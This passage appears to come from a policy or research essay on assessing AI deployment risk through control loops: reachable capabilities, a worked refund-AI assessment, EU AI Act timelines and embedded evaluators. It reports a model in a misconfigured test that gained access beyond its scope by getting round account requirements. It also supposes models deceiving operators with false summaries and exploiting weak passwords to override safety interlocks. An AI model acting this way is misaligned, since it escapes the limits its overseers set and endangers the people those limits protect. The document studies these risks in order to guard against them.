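Both tests assume that the loop stays the same when the model changes, but a capable agent can find new tools, gain permissions or persuade its supervisor, and the diagram then no longer matches the loop. This is a serious objection to assessing risk by position, and the incidents in Anthropic's tests show that it arises in practice. The misconfiguration gave Mythos 5 an internet connection, and the model worked out how to get the other access it needed. It had no account on the software repository it was trying to use, and opening one required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried to find the money for a number, failed, and switched to a free, disposable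 email service that the repository hadn't blocked.

Researchers who classify deployments have run into the same difficulty. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sets capabilities aside because experts don't agree on which ones could lead to loss of control, or at what level. It focuses on the deployment context, the system's affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions. But it also tells assessors to allow for future systems that manipulate users into granting more affordances and permissions, and how much to allow depends on how persuasive the system is. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, counts altering an agent's permissions as a capability, alongside executing code.

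The best reply is to bound a component's control authority by what it could reach, not by what someone assigned to it. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish a system's contextual capabilities from its reachable capabilities. Contextual capabilities are what it could do now with the affordances it has, and reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain using those it has. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can open a calculator.

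The bound can be worked out step by step. Let $A_0$ be the set of actions that a deployment assigns to a component, and let $g_m(A)$ be the further actions that model $m$ could obtain by using the actions in $A$. Then

$$A_{k+1} = A_k \cup g_m(A_k),$$

and the component's reach is the set that remains once nothing more can be added.

In the third town, $A_0$ includes setting the pumps up to the evening cap and writing the operator's hourly summary. A basic control program can't gain any other actions, so its reach is $A_0$. A model that can write a convincing false summary could get the operator to suspend the cap, which would add higher pump speeds to the model's reach. The operator's approval still appears in the diagram, but it no longer limits the model. If the model could also exploit a weak password on the plant's network, it might raise the level at which the interlock trips, and could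 then overfill the tank with nothing to stop it.

The diagram and the assigned permissions are the same for all these models. Only $g_m$ differs, and determining it requires a capability evaluation. Assessing risk by position therefore can't replace capability testing, but it makes the tests more specific. An assessor needs to know whether this model could mislead this operator or get through this network, and general scores for persuasion or hacking are only a rough guide to that.

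An assessor could skip evaluating the model by assuming that it can use every possible route. This works for a machine with no connections, since even a very capable model would have no route to use. But nearly every useful deployment has at least one route, because somebody reads the output. If the assessor assumes that any model could persuade any reader of anything, there is no clear limit to what even the model that drafts reports for the first town could cause. The assessor may also miss a route, as OpenAI did when its agents turned a software repository into a message board.

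Anthropic has since built tests that measure reach fairly directly, including tasks that a model can't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment. But a good result is only an estimate of reach. Anthropic's release tests didn't predict the incidents because it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and contained mixed signals about whether it was real. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances. By the same reasoning, a model upgrade should prompt an audit, because it can extend the system's reach without any change in permissions.

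### Ranking deployments

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, break down the risk from a given source of danger as

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}.$$

"Hazard" here means how severe and common the danger is, not a system state as in STPA. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. An extended version divides by the ability to cope, meaning how well people can recover from an accident.

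For an AI deployment, the hazard is what the model might do wrong and how often. Exposure is how many people and systems its actions reach, and vulnerability is how easily those actions harm them. Tests of the model mostly measure the hazard. The model's position in the control loop mostly determines exposure and vulnerability. It also mostly determines the ability to cope with harm, because it includes whether anyone can undo an action. An assessor who looks at only one factor can rank two deployments in the wrong order.

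Suppose a weak model sets the pumps in one town every half hour, or 17,520 times a year. If one setting in 10,000 is dangerous and the interlock stops nine out of ten of those, the tank overflows about once every six years. In another town, a much stronger model runs on an isolated computer and drafts a monthly report. If one report in a thousand is seriously misleading, that happens about once every 83 years, and a colleague may notice the error. The weaker model carries the greater risk, although a ranking by dangerous capabilities would put the stronger one first.

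A frontier model taking a cybersecurity exercise carries more risk than the weaker pump model if the supposedly isolated exercise environment has an internet connection that nobody has noticed. The frontier model may then be able to break into organisations that never agreed to take part, and nobody can say in advance where the damage would end. The pump model's worst mistake would flood a street or leave one town's hydrants dry. A ranking by assigned authority would still put the pump model first, because the frontier model was given no authority over any real system.

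Multiplying separate scores for the model and its position would also get the second comparison wrong, because the exercise would score close to zero for exposure. Hendrycks and Mazeika say their multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", and here the interaction is strong, because the number of organisations the exercise exposes depends on how good the model is at finding a way out.

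## How an assessment of a whole deployment could be carried out

Suppose an online retailer receives 1,000 refund claims a day, worth €50 each on average, and wants an AI model to handle them. The AI would read the customer's message, photographs and order history, then pay the claim, reject it or pass it to staff. A benchmark can measure how well the model reads a receipt, but the retailer's losses will also depend on how much the AI may pay out, how soon someone notices a mistake, and what customers learn from its decisions. An assessment of the whole deployment covers these too, and each step of it should end in a limit that the retailer can measure.

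### Choosing which deployments to assess

Fully analyzing every use of AI could take too long. If the retailer uses AI in forty places and each analysis takes an engineer three weeks, the total is 120 weeks. Screening each use for an hour, then fully analyzing only the five that matter most, would reduce that to 16 weeks.

The 2021 scheme by Williams and Yampolskiy would suit this screening. As well as scoring delay, observability, human attention and ease of correction, the assessor looks up two ratings. Coupling and the complexity of interactions determine the risk of a system accident. The energy in the system and the "knowledge gap", or how far a technology's use has outrun people's understanding of it, determine the likely damage and who would suffer it. The assessor also grades the AI itself from 0 to 3 on traits such as autonomy and its potential to escape confinement. Fixed rules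 then turn the scores into precautions. The refund AI might score like this:

| What the assessor scores | Refund AI | Recommended precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, observability and attention | Minutes; 2 out of 5; a daily check | Add monitoring, because mistakes take effect quickly and are hard to see |
| Ease of correction | 4 out of 5 while staff can take over | Keep a non-AI backup if this score drops and the system can't go offline |
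| Coupling and complexity | Medium and moderate, so medium accident risk | Simplify what surrounds the AI and centralise control |
| Energy and knowledge gap | Low and medium, so low damage | None |
| Autonomy | Level 2, an agent that pursues goals over repeated steps | Secure the system as if the AI were a weak human adversary, train staff and set up an ethics board |

Most of these precautions are sensible, but energy is a poor guide to the damage software can do. Computers count as low-energy, so Knight Capital's order router would probably have rated low for damage. The separate estimate of maximum damage should catch such cases, but it depends on what the assessor can imagine. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a Roomba robot vacuum could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. In a footnote, they concede that a similar robot did more harm than they had thought possible when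 it got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

The scheme also has no entry for gain or the number of copies, and the assessor scores a description of the system without testing it. The retailer could fix the worst of these problems by adding questions about how much money the AI can move in a day and how many copies act at once.

### Recording its position

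The refund AI handles €50,000 a day, so it gets the full assessment. The first step is to record the six attributes of its position and set a limit for each.

| Attribute | Refund AI | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Messages, photographs and order history | The warehouse matches 95% of returned items to their refunds within 14 days |
| Control authority | Pays claims without approval | €100 per refund and €60,000 a day |
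| Speed relative to the process | Decides in seconds, while a returned item takes ten days to arrive | Money leaves 24 hours after the decision |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel a payment before it leaves, but rarely recover it afterwards | Staff can cancel all pending payments within an hour |
| Who checks it | Refund staff | They check 100 random approvals a day before the money leaves |
| Number of copies | Up to five at busy times | All copies share one daily cap |

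The daily cap is high enough for a busy day, and together with the checks it limits the loss. If the AI approved every claim and nobody noticed until the items failed to arrive ten days later, the retailer could pay out up to €600,000. If staff notice within a day, they can cancel most of a single day's payments. Sharing the cap across all copies of the AI also limits the loss, because five copies with a cap of €60,000 each could pay out €300,000 a day.

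### Drawing the loop and checking the drawing

The control structure has five parts:

- The finance manager sets the caps and receives monthly totals.
- Refund staff can overrule the AI, cancel payments or switch the AI off.
- The AI decides claims.
- The payment system enforces the caps.
- The warehouse scans returned items and reports them to the finance manager.

The refund staff are responsible for catching bad refunds, but nobody tells them whether an item came back. The retailer therefore requires the warehouse to report returned items to them within one day of scanning.

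A tidy diagram can give false assurance, because it shows how people think the business works. To test it, the retailer can trace 60 past refunds through the diagram. It might find that store managers still issue refunds through an old till program that ignores the caps. If all 60 followed the diagram, some refunds could still bypass it. When $n$ random cases contain no exceptions, the highest exception rate $p$ that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

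$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 refunds, that is 5%. The retailer should also check what the AI could reach beyond its assigned permissions, for instance by having testers use its login to try to raise the cap or change a customer's bank details. The limit for this test is zero successful attempts.

Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams from the same sources, and that the methods make these judgements open to audit but don't remove them. It helps that they compare each requirement with the evidence, mark it as evidenced, violated or unknown, and turn every unknown into a request for information. The retailer could do the same for each line in its diagram and refuse to launch while any line that carries a stop command is marked unknown.

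The next step is to list the unsafe control actions. These are four for the command "approve a refund".

| Type | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A customer with a valid claim goes unpaid | No valid claim waits more than 14 days |
| Given when unsafe | The AI pays for an item that arrived undamaged | No more than 2% of refunds are unjustified |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The AI pays for an expensive item before the warehouse has scanned it | No refund above €100 without a scan |
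| Stopped too soon or held too long | Told to pay every claim during a product recall, the AI carries on after the recall ends | Every such instruction expires after seven days unless staff renew it |

### Testing with customers who learn

Customers may share the wording of claims that worked, so each false claim the AI pays can lead to more. Suppose 20 new false claims arrive each week, and each one the retailer pays prompts $g$ more the following week. The AI handles a share $s$ of all claims, chosen at random, and pays a share $a$ of the false ones it sees. Staff handle the rest and pay a share $b$ of the false ones. If $f_t$ is the number of false claims in week $t$, then

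$$f_{t+1} = 20 + g\,\big(s\,a + (1-s)\,b\big)\,f_t.$$

The multiplier in front of $f_t$ is the gain around the loop. With $g$ at 1.5, an AI that pays 80% of false claims and staff who pay 20%, the results are:

| Share of claims the AI handles | Gain | False claims a week, eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 31 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 80 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 800 |
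| 100% | 1.20 | No limit |

Testing the AI on old claims would miss this, because those customers wrote their claims for human staff and can't react to the AI. The retailer needs closed-loop tests, in which the AI's decisions affect the claims it receives next.

The assessment can start with a simulation in which customers copy whatever works. This is cheap and harms nobody, and the retailer can use it to measure $a$ by giving the AI a few hundred false claims. But $g$ has to be guessed, so the retailer should try a range of values. A reasonable limit is a gain below 0.5, which leaves a margin for error in the guess.

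The AI then runs silently beside the live system, making decisions that nobody acts on. This tests it on real photographs, odd requests and busy mornings. Staff are already deciding the same claims, so comparing the decisions takes little extra work, although staff also make mistakes. If the AI makes no serious error in 3,000 claims, its rate of serious errors is probably below 0.1%. Silent running still doesn't close the loop, because customers are reacting to the staff's decisions, not the AI's.

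The loop closes only when the AI has live authority, so the AI next decides 5% of claims, for refunds of up to €30. Running this stage for six weeks would give returned items time to arrive and customers time to talk to each other. But at a share of 5%, false claims rise only from 29 to 31 a week, which the retailer could easily mistake for chance. If the retailer then gave the AI every claim, the loop would run away. The retailer should instead increase the AI's share in stages and estimate the gain again at each one. With these figures, it would have to stop at about 22% of claims to keep the gain below 0.5. The AI could handle every claim only if it paid no more than a third of the false ones, which might require a better model or a rule that it pays only after the warehouse has scanned the item.

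These tests partly address the complaint that hazard analysis produces no probabilities. Refund errors are frequent and cost little, so the retailer can count them, but it can't do that for rare disasters. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million claims, it would need to process three million claims without one, which would take more than eight years.

Loss of control over an AI company's own systems is even harder to assess. Carlucci and colleagues explain that analysts can estimate the risk of cyberattacks by breaking them into standard steps and giving each a probability. For loss of control, analysts have no agreed set of steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. It therefore makes more sense to limit the damage than to estimate how often it will happen, and the daily cap does this however likely a disaster is.

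### Limits, a fallback and monitoring

The payment system should enforce the caps, so they hold even if the AI gets them wrong. When the AI reaches a cap, or when staff switch it off, claims go to people instead, and the retailer needs to know how long those people can keep up with the claims.

Suppose staff can handle 300 claims a day. With the AI off, the queue grows by 700 a day, and after six days a new claim waits 14 days, which is the limit. If the retailer has cut its staff and can handle only 100 claims a day, the wait reaches the limit in about a day and a half. A practice shutdown every few months would show whether staff can still handle 300 claims a day.

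The same problem arises on a much larger scale in infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to replace workers gradually and leave fewer chances for people to intervene in time or reverse course. They propose applying established practices for adopting risky technology to AI in American infrastructure. They want governments and companies to act now, because changing course later may be prohibitively expensive and the current wave of investment can cover the cost of extra resilience. They point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and still struggle with the resulting cyber threats. Timing also matters for the refund queue. The retailer can keep a few trained staff at modest cost, but after a year without them it would have to recruit and train a new team during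 an emergency.

Monitoring also needs a threshold for action. Suppose 2% of approved refunds are normally unjustified, and staff check 100 approvals a day and raise an alarm if they find six or more bad ones. At the normal rate, chance alone would cause an alarm about once every nine weeks. If the rate rose to 10%, the alarm would go off on the first day 94% of the time. If it rose only to 4%, the alarm would go off on about one day in five, so the retailer should also look at weekly totals. Some of the checks should cover rejected claims, because an AI that refuses everyone would pass a test based only on approvals.

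The assessment lasts only as long as the deployment stays the same. The retailer can decide in advance what will reopen it:

- **Model:** any new version goes back to silent running for 3,000 claims, then to 5% of live claims. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of an update.
- **Permissions:** a higher cap or a new tool means going through the unsafe control actions again.
- **Volume:** if claims rise more than 20% above the tested level, the retailer recalculates how long staff could cope alone.
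- **Copies:** if another of the retailer's brands starts using the AI, the retailer estimates the gain for both together.

Regulators already use parts of this procedure. EU trading rules require firms to test algorithms before use, CISA and its partners recommend an automatic return to conventional controls, and FDA change plans set out permitted updates in advance. The operational measures that Carlucci and colleagues suggest for coding agents would serve the same purpose as the refund samples.

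### Two approaches in one European law

The EU's AI Act assesses both uses and models. Its high-risk duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for. The listed uses include emergency patient triage and safety components in the supply of electricity, water and gas. A listed system can be exempt from these duties if it doesn't materially influence a decision, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exception is close to a test of the system's control authority.

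Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models have extra duties, including model evaluations and incident reporting, if a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The Commission can also consider other criteria, including how many businesses use the model, so these duties, though based on the model, take some account of how widely it is used.

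As of December 2026, the Act's rules for models are further along than its rules for high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The Act's bans on certain uses already apply.

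The July amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and a part whose failure or malfunction would endanger any of the three. An AI used solely for convenience or efficiency normally isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The third town's pump controller would therefore probably be one, even if the vendor sold it as a way to save electricity.

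This wording suits components that are dangerous when they break, but it suits coupled components less well. An AI that replaced one data centre's dip counter might not count as a safety component, even though the danger in that case came from many counters working correctly.

The transition rules also don't account for the number of copies. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a triage system used by one private clinic could spread to a hundred without meeting the new duties. The exemption spares companies from recertifying an unchanged product, but wider use adds the risk that many clinics will make errors at the same time.

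The refund AI isn't on the high-risk list. That is reasonable, since the worst it can do is much less serious than a missed emergency, but nobody would require the retailer to carry out this assessment. The retailer's main incentive would be to protect its own money, so it would have less reason to look for valid claims that the AI wrongly rejects.

### Who has the information

The developer knows how the model behaves in tests and which version is running, while the retailer knows the caps, the queue and how long a parcel takes. Neither can estimate the gain on its own, because it depends on both how the model responds to false claims and how customers respond to the model.

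The amended AI Act requires companies to share some of this information. A company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. If another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its documentation and the system's known limitations and failure modes, and must allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses beforehand. These rules do not cover the refund AI, so the retailer would have to ask for the same information and access in its contract.

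Outside assessors have recently gained more access to AI developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, risk can depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that testing a model just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

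In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. The aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators'. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

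Redactions can still leave the public with conclusions it can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. Companies should have less reason to hide much of what a hazard analysis needs. For example, a rival gains little from knowing how long an alert takes to reach the person who can stop an agent, although an attacker might gain something.

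OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them, including while OpenAI's own staff are using the models. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. That review is useful, but it is less relevant to what a deployed model is connected to.

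OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but calls the partners credible and their investigations valuable. The short visits are also a drawback for assessing a deployment, because safeguards can weaken over months. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access (quoted in EconoTimes).

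All of this helps with loops inside AI companies, but an assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI still won't see the retailer's warehouse or its queue of claims.

### Loops that cross firms

A developer and a customer can share all their information and still miss some loops. Suppose four shops use refund AIs from different suppliers, and each AI pays 80% of false claims. Every false claim that a shop pays prompts 0.4 more at that shop and 0.4 at each of the other three, because customers swap advice online. A shop that tested its AI alone would measure a gain of 0.32, well within its limit of 0.5, and each supplier sees only one shop. Across the four shops, however, the gain is 1.28, so the number of false claims keeps growing at all of them.

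In financial markets and power grids, exchanges and grid operators can see many firms at once. US regulators could reconstruct the 2010 crash from many firms' trades, and PJM could see data centres with different owners disconnect together. Retailers have no equivalent, but a trade body or payment company could collect each shop's weekly count of false claims, without customers' names, and warn all the shops if the total rises for four weeks in a row. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers' monitoring must include, where relevant, an analysis of how their system interacts with other AI systems. But a provider can analyse only the interactions it can see, and its competitors have little reason to share their data.

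Infrastructure has a further loop, which Pendleton and colleagues describe as a two-way dependency. Power companies increasingly use AI to manage the grid, and AI depends on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore shut down a tool that operators need to restore power. A utility can test for this before relying on such a tool by cutting the connection to the data centre during a drill and timing how long its staff can run the grid without the tool.
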